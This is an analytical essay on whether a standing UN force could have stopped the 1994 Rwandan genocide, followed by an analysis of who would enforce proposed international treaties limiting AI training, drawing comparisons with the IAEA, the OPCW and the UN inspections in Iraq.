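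## Whether a ready force could have stopped the Rwandan genocide

Kaysen and Rathjens doubted that a UN volunteer force would have made much difference in the conflicts they reviewed, but they named Rwanda as a possible exception. To stop the genocide, the Security Council would have had to send a force that arrived in time and was strong enough to end the killing. A standing force would help most with arriving in time. It might still be too weak, and the same fifteen governments on the Council would still decide whether to send it.

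### The UN mission and the massacres

Rwanda's civil war began in 1990, when the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army made up mainly of exiles from the Tutsi minority, invaded the country, then governed by members of the Hutu majority. The two sides signed a peace agreement in August 1993 and asked for a UN force to oversee it. According to the independent inquiry the UN published in 1999, a planning team estimated that the job needed 4,500 troops. The United States had suggested 100, and UN officials in New York asked for about 2,500 because they did not expect the Security Council to accept more.

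Roméo Dallaire, a Canadian general, commanded the UN force in Rwanda. In January 1994 an informant told him that a Hutu militia planned to kill some Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw its troops. The informant also had orders to register all the Tutsi in Kigali, the capital, and suspected the purpose was to exterminate them. Dallaire wanted to raid one of the militia's arms caches, but UN headquarters held that his mandate did not allow it.

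| Date in 1994 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 April | Unknown attackers shoot down the Rwandan president's plane; the massacres begin within hours |
| 7 April | Rwandan soldiers kill the prime minister and ten Belgian peacekeepers |
| 9–13 April | About 1,000 French and Belgian troops evacuate foreigners and leave |
| 21 April | The Council votes to cut the UN force, which had about 2,500 troops when the massacres began, to about 270 |
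| 29 April | Secretary-General Boutros-Ghali asks the Council to consider forceful action |
| 17 May | The Council raises the force's limit to 5,500 |
| 19 June | The force has 503 troops |
| 22 June | The Council authorises a French-led operation |
| 18 July | The RPF controls all of Rwanda except the French zone and declares a ceasefire |
| 25 July | The UN force has 550 troops |

The inquiry estimates that the killers murdered about 800,000 people, mostly Tutsi, in around a hundred days.

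The militia's plan for the Belgians worked. On 12 April Belgium told Boutros-Ghali it would withdraw, and it then lobbied the Council to pull out the whole mission. The rest of the force was in poor condition. Most units had one or two days' drinking water, only five of the force's armoured vehicles were roadworthy, and the Bangladeshi contingent soon stopped responding to orders. The inquiry still concluded that 2,500 troops "should have been able to stop or at least limit" such massacres. That is believable for a well-equipped force of that size, but not for Dallaire's.

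### Dallaire's 5,000 troops

Dallaire's best-known claim has been reported in two versions. In May 1994 two American senators reported him as saying that with troops and the right mandate he could have prevented most of the killing. *A Rwandan Retrospective*, a paper on a later military conference, reports him as saying that 5,000 troops could have saved thousands of people. This weaker claim is almost certainly true, since even the few hundred peacekeepers who stayed protected thousands in Kigali, but the senators' version is much harder to establish.

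The conference met at Georgetown University in January 1997 to test the claim. In *Preventing Genocide*, Feil (1998) describes how a panel of senior officers from several countries worked through the operation Dallaire would have run with five infantry battalions. Two would have flown into Kigali to secure the city and silence the radio stations that were inciting murder. A third would have driven from Uganda down the eastern side of the country. The last two would then have moved into the north-west and west, and later the south, before the violence could spread there. Dallaire expected the RPF to stop fighting once the massacres ended.

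Some of the officers disagreed. They doubted that soldiers could tell genocidal killing from ordinary combat, or that the RPF would halt an offensive it was winning. Most of the killing took place behind government lines, so a force that acted only against the killers would seem to be helping the RPF. These officers wanted to land all 5,000 troops at once and stop all the violence, including the RPF's advance. This would have been very risky, because the RPF's advance eventually ended most of the genocide.

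Feil concluded that 5,000 modern troops, drawn mainly from one country and sent between 7 and 21 April, could have significantly changed the outcome. He modelled the force on a ready brigade of the American 101st Airborne Division, which would have needed about 90 to 100 flights by large transport aircraft. He based his conclusion on experienced officers' judgement of what such a brigade can do, and didn't estimate how many lives it would have saved.

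### Kuperman's calculation

In *The Limits of Humanitarian Intervention*, the American scholar Alan Kuperman estimates that even if Western leaders had ordered an intervention as soon as they knew of a nationwide genocide, it would have saved no more than a quarter of the 500,000 Tutsi who died.

He estimates from the 1991 census and normal population growth that about 650,000 Tutsi lived in Rwanda in April 1994. About 150,000 survived, so about 500,000 died. The inquiry's total is higher partly because it includes Hutu victims.

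In the first days of the genocide, most Tutsi fled to churches, schools and stadiums, where they could often hold off crowds armed with clubs and machetes by throwing stones. From about 13 April, soldiers and police arrived with guns and grenades and broke these defences. He estimates that about 250,000 Tutsi were dead by 21 April, and that only about 300,000 were still alive at the end of the month.

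The third step is about when the warning came. Early news reports focused on Kigali, described the violence as a civil war and suggested that it was dying down. He concludes that President Clinton could not have known of a nationwide genocide until about 20 April.

The last step is transport. He assumes an American force of about 13,500 soldiers, whose equipment would bring the total weight to 26,550 tons. Rwanda has no coast, and he thought the region's airfields could handle 800 tons a day at best:

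26,550 ÷ 800 ≈ 33 days.

Preparation and other delays would bring this to about 40 days. The troops who landed first could have controlled Kigali within about two weeks of the order and stopped large-scale killing in the countryside between 15 and 25 May. About 275,000 Tutsi would then have survived:

275,000 − 150,000 = 125,000 lives saved, or 25 per cent of the 500,000 deaths.

He also considered a force of 6,000 that would stay out of areas where the two armies were fighting. It would have saved about 100,000 people, nearly as many as the larger force, because it could have reached the countryside sooner.

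Deaths were concentrated early in the genocide, and this affects these results more than any other factor. The table below uses his death figures but assumes an earlier order, on 8 April, and a faster force that stops the killing two weeks after the order. Two weeks is optimistic, because the 10,000 tons he allows for the force of 6,000 would take twelve and a half days to land at 800 tons a day.

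| Date of the order | Lives saved if the killing stops 25–35 days later, as he assumes | Lives saved if it stops 14 days later |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | About 125,000 | Just under 150,000 |
| 8 April | Between 125,000 and 150,000 | About 250,000 |

An earlier order or a faster force alone would have saved at most about 25,000 more people. Both together would have doubled the number saved. A standing force could have arrived faster, but that would have made little difference if the order had still come on 20 April.

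### What governments knew

In *Shame; Rationalizing Western Apathy on Rwanda*, Des Forges (2000), a Human Rights Watch consultant who wrote the organization's history of the genocide, disputes the date of the warning. She argues that American officials knew the essential facts by 8 April: extremists had murdered the country's legitimate leaders, soldiers had been killing Tutsi for two days, and the violence had spread beyond Kigali. Three months earlier, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had predicted in a study that renewed violence could kill half a million people.

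In a reply printed with her letter, Kuperman says this prediction was the worst of three scenarios in a low-level study that probably never reached the president. He adds that Des Forges herself did not raise the prospect of genocide in a 17 April newspaper article.

He makes a good case that it was unclear what was happening. But his test is demanding, because a government doesn't need to be certain of a nationwide genocide before it reinforces peacekeepers during a massacre. Dallaire asked for 5,000 more troops on 10 April, when he still thought the killing was mutual and confined to the capital. An order could therefore have been given ten days before the date in the calculation.

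Des Forges also thinks he exaggerates how fast the Tutsi died. His answer to this is stronger, since he can quote her own book, which says that "hundreds of thousands of Tutsi" had been killed within two weeks. Evidence from the western prefecture of Kibuye also suggests that the killing was fast, since three-quarters of the Tutsi from there were dead by the end of April.

They disagree most about whether foreign action would have changed the killers' behaviour. According to Human Rights Watch, the organisers used two weeks of international inaction to argue that they could succeed, which helped them recruit killers and silence opponents. If so, troops arriving in the first week might have prevented many murders in places they never reached, and the calculation omits this effect. Des Forges points out that the organisers twice called off attacks on hundreds of Tutsi in a Kigali hotel after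 angry calls from foreign governments.

Kuperman, by contrast, thinks news of an intervention would probably have made the organisers hurry to kill the remaining witnesses, because they were already guilty of genocide. Some militias did this as the RPF approached, but the RPF came to defeat them, and they might have responded differently to a force that offered a ceasefire. The hotel is also weak evidence about the rest of the country, because the killers were generally more careful where foreigners were watching. The events of 1994 can't settle how the killers would have reacted to an intervention, and their reaction could have greatly raised or lowered the number of lives saved.

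### Enough troops to stop the killing

Estimates of the force needed vary widely. Dallaire's was 5,000 troops and Kuperman's was 13,500, while a Los Angeles Times opinion article, *Bill Clinton May Be Sorry, but the President Made the Right Choice*, suggested at least 38,000. Kuperman objects that Dallaire's plan would have left only about 1,000 soldiers to police Kigali, or three for every thousand residents. In the countryside, commanders would have had to leave most areas unprotected or scatter their troops in small, vulnerable groups.

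On the other hand, small units kept people alive while they stayed. About 2,000 people took refuge with Belgian peacekeepers at a technical school in Kigali. The militia waited outside until the Belgians left on 11 April, then murdered many of the people sheltering there. This suggests that a few hundred determined soldiers could have protected several such places, at least in the city.

In June, France offered to lead an operation to protect civilians until the enlarged UN force was ready, and Boutros-Ghali urged the Council to agree. Ten members voted in favour, while Brazil, China, New Zealand, Nigeria and Pakistan abstained. French troops set up a protected zone in the south-west. Feil credits them with saving thousands of people without losing a soldier, and a member of his panel saw this as proof that a modern force with clear rules could control the violence.

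That conclusion is too strong. France had been the power most closely linked to the dead president, as Human Rights Watch notes, so government soldiers had less reason to fight the French than to fight a force sent to defeat them. The operation also came after most of the victims were dead. It shows that intervention could save lives even in late June, but it is weak evidence of how much resistance troops would have met in April.

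The proposed UN volunteer forces would have had between 5,000 and 10,600 soldiers to deploy, which is at the lower end of what Rwanda required. They would also have needed aircraft, which is why Feil's panel considered American participation crucial.

### The vote to send it

On 21 April the Council still had well over a thousand troops in Rwanda, even after the Belgian contingent had left, and it voted unanimously to remove most of them. Nigeria had proposed strengthening the mission a week earlier. The United States at first wanted to withdraw the mission completely, and Britain argued that conditions could turn dangerous as quickly as they had in Somalia. According to the United Nations inquiry, one of Boutros-Ghali's advisers reported as late as 3 May that no delegation supported forceful action. Sparing American soldiers can't have been the United States' only concern, because it had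 no contingent in the mission and was then completing its restrictive rules on peace operations.

Supporters of a standing force believe that cheap, available troops would have changed these decisions. Feil argues that a force ready to act when political leaders direct it would remove a constraint on how they respond to a crisis, but he doubts that states would give the UN such a force. Scheffer also thinks the lack of a suitable force contributed to the failure in Rwanda.

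The April vote supports the case for a standing force more than it first appears to. The troops in Rwanda belonged to their governments, and Belgium had just withdrawn its contingent. It could not have recalled soldiers employed by the UN, so the militia would have had less to gain by killing ten of them. Boutros-Ghali told the Council that the mission could not continue its work unless someone replaced the Belgians or Belgium reversed its decision. If he had had a reserve battalion, he could have offered a replacement the same day.

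Available troops would also have ended an argument that wasted time in May. Boutros-Ghali was asking African governments for soldiers, but they wanted to know the force's size, cost and equipment before committing any. Nigeria's ambassador called this a "chicken and egg" situation. The Council was also concerned about cost, and on 5 April, the day before the president's death, it had again asked for savings in the mission.

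These arguments are reasonable, but they assume that the main objections were practical. Several Council members resisted using the word "genocide" in May and June, and the inquiry concluded that some states were reluctant because they lacked the will to act. Such governments might not have deployed a ready force. They might also have refused to create one, as Sadruddin Aga Khan suspected, because it would take away an excuse for doing nothing.

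The case for a ready force is much stronger after 17 May, when the Council had voted for 5,500 troops and nineteen governments with standby pledges declined to supply them. The Foreign Service Journal (2019) carries an American diplomat's recollection that the Council took more than a month to expand the mandate, and that getting troops and equipment to Rwanda took another three. A standing force could have removed most of the second delay. On Kuperman's figures, about 150,000 Tutsi died after the end of April. If those deaths were spread evenly over the 79 days to 18 July, a force that stopped the killing on 31 May, two weeks after the vote, would have saved people for the remaining 48 days:

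150,000 × 48/79 ≈ 91,000 lives.

This figure is probably too high. The plan before the Council relied on deterrence and allowed force only in self-defence. The United States also wanted to send one battalion and some observers first, and the Council did not endorse the detailed deployment plan until 8 June. But even half that number would be a large effect for a force of 5,000.

More lives were at stake in the decisions made before April. Early in 1994, Dallaire repeatedly asked for more troops and a stronger mandate, and Belgium pressed for both. The United States and Britain blocked reinforcement because of the cost and the danger to peacekeepers. Kuperman considers reinforcement the only proposal with a good chance of preventing the genocide, since 5,000 well-equipped troops would have given Kigali sixteen soldiers for every thousand residents. A standing force would have weakened both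 objections, because its soldiers would already have been paid and no government would have been risking its own army. But Human Rights Watch found that UN officials did not convey the gravity of Dallaire's warnings to the Security Council, so members without their own sources in Rwanda misjudged the danger. Those members would have had little reason to send even a standing force.

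## Who would enforce the proposed international AI agreements

No treaty yet limits how powerful an AI system a company or government may build. Several researchers have proposed one because they fear that developers could lose control of systems much more capable than people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned of this danger, published a full draft in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, until researchers know how to make it safe. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it.

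The draft creates an international body to oversee the ban. The body would have inspectors and technical staff, but no soldiers.

### What the inspectors would check

Companies create an AI model by training it, which takes an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft limits the number of calculations. It bans training runs of more than 10^24 calculations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval, and smaller ones are unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 calculations, so the ban would cover training runs as large as some that companies have already completed.

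Inspectors can count calculations only if they know where the chips are. Under the draft, any cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared data centre. Inspectors there could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the owner's declared work to see whether the results match. They would also track new chips from the factory onwards. This is easier because one Taiwanese company makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips.

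Smaller clusters would need no supervision. Scher and colleagues chose the limit of sixteen chips by working out how long a run would take on them. If each chip sustains 989 trillion operations a second, half its top speed at low numerical precision, the time needed to reach the lower threshold is:

10^22 ÷ (16 × 989 trillion) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or about 7.3 days.

A run of 10^24 operations would take a hundred times as long, or two years. But this protection would wear off. The draft's commentary cites an estimate that better methods cut the calculations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After four years, a model that now takes 10^24 operations would take:

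10^24 ÷ 3^4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^22 operations, or about nine days on the same sixteen chips.

The draft therefore also bans research that would make training much more efficient. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. This ban would be much harder to enforce, because a few people working on a new method might need only ordinary computers, while a data centre with 100,000 chips is difficult to hide.

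### Finding, declaring, punishing and using force

Suppose a company trains a banned model in a secret data centre. Someone has to find the data centre, and someone has to declare that the host country broke the agreement. Other countries can then impose non-military penalties, such as sanctions or a ban on chip sales, or they can destroy the data centre. People call all four powers "enforcement", but different bodies can hold them.

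The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) holds mainly the first two. It checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and monitors more than 700 declared facilities with the help of over 1,400 cameras. In September 2005, its 35-member board voted 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, to declare that Iran had broken its inspection agreement. The board later reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 without the Council's permission.

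In 2017, a joint investigation by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) blamed the Syrian government for a nerve gas attack. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed an extension of the investigation. The following year, members of the chemical weapons treaty voted to let the OPCW itself identify those responsible for attacks. A veto could no longer stop it from declaring a breach, but it still had little power to punish one. In 2021, members suspended Syria's voting rights in the OPCW. By then, the United States, Britain and France had bombed Syrian sites on their own authority.

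### The two-member council in the MIRI draft

The draft puts an Executive Council in charge, with only the United States and China as its first members. Under it, a technical body would run the inspections and, in an emergency, could change the limits on training for thirty days. Scher and colleagues compare their council to the IAEA's board, but unlike the board, the council needs every member's agreement for any positive decision. Each member can also veto the technical body's decisions.

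The table compares the draft with the two existing organisations.

| Power | IAEA | OPCW | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a breach | Its inspectors, with intelligence from states | Its inspectors | The technical body's inspectors, plus separate American and Chinese checks |
| Declaring it | The board, by majority | Its member states, by two-thirds if they cannot all agree | The Executive Council, unanimously |
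| Non-military costs | Mainly states and the Security Council | Mainly states and the Security Council | The council can demand the surrender of chips or call for sanctions; states carry them out |
| Using force | States or the Security Council | States or the Security Council | Any country in the agreement, subject to later review |

The United States and China have the most power over each other's declared training. Inspectors from both countries must be present at any run that needs approval, and either country can refuse it. China could therefore stop an American company from starting a run, even if no other country objected. The technical body must also pass everything it learns to both governments.

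Suppose China suspects that an American company is secretly training AI in a hidden data centre. It notifies the American government, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If China is not satisfied, it can ask the council for a challenge inspection, a search of a suspected site at short notice. The United States would have to open the site within 24 hours, but only if the council had approved the inspection unanimously. The United States is one of the council's two members, so it could block the inspection.

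This reverses the rule in the chemical weapons treaty, on which Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections. Under that treaty, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote to stop it. The MIRI draft also caps challenge inspections at twenty a year in each country and lets the inspected country reject individual inspectors.

The American government could also block a declaration that it had broken the agreement, which would also block any order to give up chips. China could still impose its own sanctions or take the case to the UN Security Council. The draft lists such an appeal among the steps that should normally come before force, and the commentary says the council's recommendations may go to UN bodies. But the United States has a veto in the Security Council as well.

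This arrangement is defensible because an agreement needs both the United States and China, the leading AI powers, and neither is likely to join a body that could outvote it. Both already have large intelligence services, and the draft forbids them to hide activities from each other's satellites and other remote sensors. If both governments also believe that superintelligence would kill their own people, they may agree to inspections that the rules let them refuse. The draft depends heavily on that belief, because its formal procedure is easiest to use against countries without a seat on the council.

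### Protective actions

The draft gives each country that signs it the power to use force. A signatory with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the limits may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The target can be another signatory or a country that never signed.

Protective actions must be necessary, proportionate and normally a last resort. The attacking country must state publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not annex territory or try to change the other country's government. Other signatories promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards, but again has to be unanimous, so the United States or China could block any finding against itself.

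The trigger is also broader than the word "superintelligence" suggests. Under the draft's definitions, any unauthorised development above the training limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a secret training run half the size of DeepSeek-R1's would qualify. A strike would still have to be proportionate, but the country that launched it would be the first to judge whether it was.

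Scher and colleagues argue that countries will attack a programme they consider deadly whatever a treaty permits, and that stating this openly in the agreement can deter cheating and set limits on the attacks. They cite as precedents the 2025 strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it obstructed UN weapons inspectors. These cases show that states do use force in this way, but in both, much stronger countries attacked a weaker one. An attack on an American or Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear powers, so threatening one would be much less credible.

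The legal argument is also weak. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which mentions an armed attack. Training an AI model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Signatories might be able to waive their own right to object to a strike, but they cannot waive the rights of a country that did not join.

### Switching off chips

If someone could disable the chips remotely, they might be able to stop a breach without sanctions or bombs. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) call their version a "Compute Pause Button". Hardware would cap the size of a training run, and owners of chips would need a licence to keep using them. They compare this to income tax that employers deduct before paying wages, whereas seizing illegal chips or fining a data centre would be like collecting unpaid tax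 later.

Al Ramiah and colleagues separate the tasks of setting rules, enforcing them and checking compliance. This separation works well for companies, since a national regulator can fine them and send the police. If a government runs the forbidden training itself, its own regulator and police are unlikely to stop it. Most of the proposal's mechanisms come from earlier work at MIRI, so it is not independent evidence that the technology would work.

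The MIRI draft lets inspectors use chips that the Executive Council can disable remotely if it cannot verify how the owner is using them. This comes closest to giving the international body a means of coercion of its own. How much it would help depends on what happens when the council disagrees:

| Design | If the United States refuses to act against its own chips | If China refuses to let American chips continue |
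|---|---|---|
| Chips run until both members order them off | They keep running | They keep running unless the United States also wants them off |
| Chips stop unless both members renew a licence | They stop if China withholds renewal | They stop |

The second design would give each government real power over the other. Scher and colleagues mention licences of this kind, and switches that would let China and the United States shut down each other's chips, but leave both out of their text. They cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chip controls that could resist a capable government, and think adding them to existing chips might take another year or two. The design also faces a political obstacle, because each government would be letting its main rival turn off data centres that its economy had come to depend on.

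Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a scenario in which NATO's members and China sign a limit on AI training but have no switches to halt each other's work. A breach might bring sanctions or a referral to the Security Council, but a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation.

This assumption leads Finke to make leaving easier. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, and the departing country must give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. It can still face protective actions after it leaves. Finke recommends four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, since the fastest any leading AI data centre has been built so far is about four months. Signatories could then respond if an outsider suddenly began to catch up. He argues that a state with no acceptable way out is more likely to cheat.

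The stricter rule makes sense if a single country building superintelligence would kill everyone. But the United States or China could ignore it, and other countries could respond only with sanctions or war. After withdrawing from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, and the UN sanctions that followed did not end its nuclear programme.

### What the United States and China have agreed

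Diplomacy has reached a much earlier stage. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which describe the same two steps but use different names. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, while the Chinese text calls it AI. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

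On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue, but warned against illusions about their differences. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new restrictions because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

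The agreement does not limit anyone's AI training or provide for inspections of data centres. The channel might help a government learn about an accident, but only if the other government chooses to report it. A week after Bessent's speech, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

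Specialists interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the US-China talks to produce comprehensive rules. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said a likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent, a program that acts on its own, breaking into computer systems in either country. He said each government would first have to make its AI companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which ones to pass on.

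## Whether the UN's record applies to an AI authority

The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk about AI and report some incidents, so no government has yet had to decide whether an international authority should be able to force states to comply. The UN's history suggests how that decision might go. The argument has four steps:

1. States never gave the UN an army of its own or a binding call on theirs.
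2. Their main reasons were lasting ones. They feared that the force might act against them, needed their troops for other purposes, distrusted a shared commander and disliked the cost.
3. The same reasons would apply to an AI authority.
4. An AI authority could therefore coerce a state only through national forces whose governments were willing to use them.

This argument is a reconstruction, and no government or researcher has put it forward in this form. The first two steps summarise the UN's history, and the last two are inferred from it. The conclusion depends on the assumption that coercion requires soldiers, which may not be true of a body that controls computer chips.

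### Refusal or failure to agree

In 1947, states disagreed about the terms for arming the UN rather than refusing to arm it. But the poor response to the UN's request for troops in 1951 and the Security Council's preference for conditional pledges in 1995 point to a more lasting reluctance. Roosevelt and the British had also ruled out an international police force before the Dumbarton Oaks talks began.

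The claim is strong for a standing force but weaker for binding promises of national troops. An AI treaty might secure such promises more easily because its parties could draw up a short list of situations in which they would act, whereas the five governments in 1947 had to plan for any war anywhere.

Another objection is that the Cold War was exceptional, so the UN was never fairly tested. The Gulf crisis of 1990 partly answers this, since the United States and Britain avoided putting their forces under joint direction even when Moscow was cooperating. Even if the objection were right, it wouldn't much strengthen the case for an AI authority, because the authority's two most important members would be the United States and China, which are also rivals.

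NATO is a better counterexample. An American general has commanded its military headquarters in Europe since 1951, and European governments have accepted this in peacetime, so distrust of a foreign commander is not inevitable. However, NATO prepares to fight outsiders, and a government can more easily accept a foreign general who will never be ordered to attack its country. A UN force might have had to act against the UN's own members, and an AI authority would spend most of its time policing its members.

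### Whether a shared danger would change the calculation

Finke argues that states accept more control when they are more afraid. In his account, fear of nuclear war led governments to admit IAEA inspectors, whom they might otherwise have considered expensive or a threat to their sovereignty. He assumes that governments negotiating an AI treaty would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

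The nuclear case supports him only up to a point. States accepted IAEA inspectors but gave the agency no troops, and the five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons. In June 1946 the US delegate, Bernard Baruch, had proposed a stronger international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, with no veto to protect a state that broke the rules. The Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto and wanted the United States to give up its bombs first. The two governments could not agree, even though both knew what an atomic bomb could do to a city.

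States might have less reason to fear enforcement of AI rules than of a nuclear treaty. A state that cheats on a nuclear treaty gets a weapon it can control, but if MIRI's researchers are right, a state that builds superintelligence kills its own people along with everyone else. A government that believed this would not want to break the rules, though it would still worry about false accusations.

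Great fear of AI could also keep governments from forming a joint force, because many might be willing to use their own forces instead. A government that expected a hidden data centre to kill its citizens would probably send its own aircraft, as the MIRI draft would allow, rather than wait for an international commander to act.

### The inspectors in Iraq

The UN inspections in Iraq show how an international body fares when it depends on other countries' military force. In April 1991, after the American-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to oversee this, and gave the nuclear work to a special team under the IAEA's director. The Conversation's *Iraq weapons inspections* stresses that Iraq did not negotiate these terms.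 They were a condition for ending the war, and sanctions would continue until the Council agreed that Iraq had complied.

Iraqi officials turned inspectors away, threatened them and moved equipment before they arrived. The inspectors made progress anyway. They added up the weapons and materials that Iraq had imported or produced, subtracted what it had used or destroyed, and looked for the rest. The nuclear team uncovered secret work on uranium enrichment that the IAEA's ordinary inspections had missed.

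Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, explains in SIPRI's *The United Nations Special Commission and the Iraq Action Team* that the Security Council did not think the IAEA was suited to such intrusive work. The agency's board and general conference could not run these operations, so UNSCOM, which answered directly to the Council, decided which undeclared sites to search. Proposals for an AI authority often use the IAEA as their model. If they copy its ordinary inspections, they will adopt a method that failed in Iraq.

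UNSCOM had no troops to force its way into a site. When Iraq blocked a search, Ekéus could report to the Council and invoke the threat of renewed military action. He used the threat sparingly because he needed to keep the Council's support. According to The Conversation, Iraq gave in often enough that there were fewer air strikes than threats.

The inspectors relied on governments for intelligence as well as force. In the Carnegie Endowment's collection *Iraq* (2002), Ekéus writes that more than thirty governments gave UNSCOM information but that fewer than five did so regularly. He thought the head of its intelligence work had to come from Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, because the United States trusted those countries' services. From 1996 UNSCOM also used listening equipment inside Iraq to find out whether officials were moving hidden material.

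This help did serious damage. ABC 17 News' *Iraq Weapons Inspections Fast Facts* records that in January 1999 the United States admitted that surveillance equipment installed by the inspectors had been used to spy on Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler. The admission supported Iraq's long-standing accusation that the inspectors were spying. An AI authority would face the same suspicion, especially if, as in the MIRI draft, it had to pass everything it learned to Washington and Beijing. A third country that let inspectors into its data centres would in effect be giving both governments access.

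By then the inspections had stopped. France and Russia wanted to end them and lift the sanctions, while the United States and Britain wanted to keep up the pressure. Iraq ended its cooperation in October 1998. The inspectors left in mid-December, just before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq to punish it for obstructing the inspections, and did not return for almost four years.

After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and concluded that UNSCOM and the IAEA team had completed their task by 1997, according to SIPRI. That account comes from Ekéus, who led UNSCOM and is describing his own success, but the survey group worked for the coalition that had invaded to find the weapons, so it had no reason to exaggerate what the inspectors had achieved.

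### The plan for armed inspectors

In 2002, while the United States was threatening to invade Iraq, several people proposed giving the inspectors their own military force. In the Carnegie Endowment collection, Jessica Mathews and the retired American general Charles Boyd designed an Inspections Implementation Force. The Security Council would create it, and most of its troops would be American. Boyd suggested an armoured cavalry regiment on Iraq's border with Jordan, one or two air-mobile brigades in eastern Turkey, and at least two more brigades in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait.

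The chief inspector would decide which sites to search and whether soldiers should come along. If a site was too dangerous to enter, he could ask for aircraft to destroy it. The force's commander would decide how many troops to use and how. This would have let a UN official use military force more directly than the Military Staff Committee ever did. But Boyd also wanted the force to be able to turn quickly into an invasion army, and he wanted no critical task left to any country that might drop out. In practice the United States could have taken over the force at any time.

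The first American and British draft of a new resolution borrowed some of these ideas. The two governments showed it to other Council members but never formally proposed it. CASI, a Cambridge-based campaign against the sanctions on Iraq, published the text. The Council adopted a milder version, resolution 1441, by 15 votes to none on 8 November 2002. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441* (2002) reprints the resolution with the practical arrangements that the resolution made binding on Iraq.

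| | Carnegie plan, August 2002 | First American-British draft | Resolution 1441 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who protects the inspectors | A mainly American force under UN authority | UN security forces at their bases | UN guards at their premises; Iraq protects the staff |
| Who closes off a site | The force, which attacks Iraqi units that move | UN forces or member states (in brackets, so apparently unsettled) | Iraq, by halting its own traffic and flights |
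| What the permanent members can do | Supply troops; agree to replace the chief inspector | Place their own people on any inspection team | Suggest sites and interviews, like any other state |
| What follows if Iraq obstructs | The United States is free to invade | Any member state may use all necessary means | The inspectors report, and the Council meets |

The inspectors thus gained wide legal powers and almost no physical ones. They could search a presidential palace without notice, take scientists abroad for interviews and destroy any banned weapon they found. But Iraq, the country under investigation, had to provide their escorts and keep them safe.

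France and Russia feared that the original wording of the Security Council's resolution on Iraq would make it too easy to start a war. *Resolution 1441* (2015), a legal commentary, notes that the American-British, French and Russian drafts differed on who would decide that Iraq had broken its obligations and what would happen next. The final text sent any breach back to the Council. It also warned of "serious consequences" without defining them, so each government could vote for its own interpretation. According to a United Nations account of the meeting, the American representative said at the vote that nothing in the resolution stopped any member from enforcing UN resolutions itself.

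Iraq had agreed in September to readmit the inspectors because an American invasion looked likely. They worked for about four months and repeatedly reported finding no evidence of banned weapons, though Iraq still obstructed them and some uncertainty remained. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003 anyway. The inspectors had needed the American threat to do their work, but they had no control over whether it was carried out, even when they were getting results.

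Iraq was easier to coerce than the main parties to an AI treaty would be. It had just lost a war, and it had no nuclear weapons and no Security Council veto. An AI authority might be able to rely on other states to threaten a country in that position, but it could hardly expect them to threaten the United States or China. The success of inspections in Iraq in the 1990s is therefore weak evidence of how inspections of those two would go.

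### Coercion without soldiers

An AI authority might not need troops to enforce its rules. Advanced AI depends on chips that few companies can make, so the authority could put pressure on a government by blocking it from buying chips or by disabling the ones it has.

The simplest tool is to cut off supply. The US and Dutch governments already do this, without having asked an international body for permission. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has relaxed some of the limits. The Dutch government does not let the company ASML sell China its most advanced chip-making machines.

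Cutting off supply works slowly because it leaves existing chips running. Take a hypothetical country with a million AI chips, of which one in ten fails each year. After three years without deliveries it would have:

1,000,000 × 0.9^3 = 729,000 chips.

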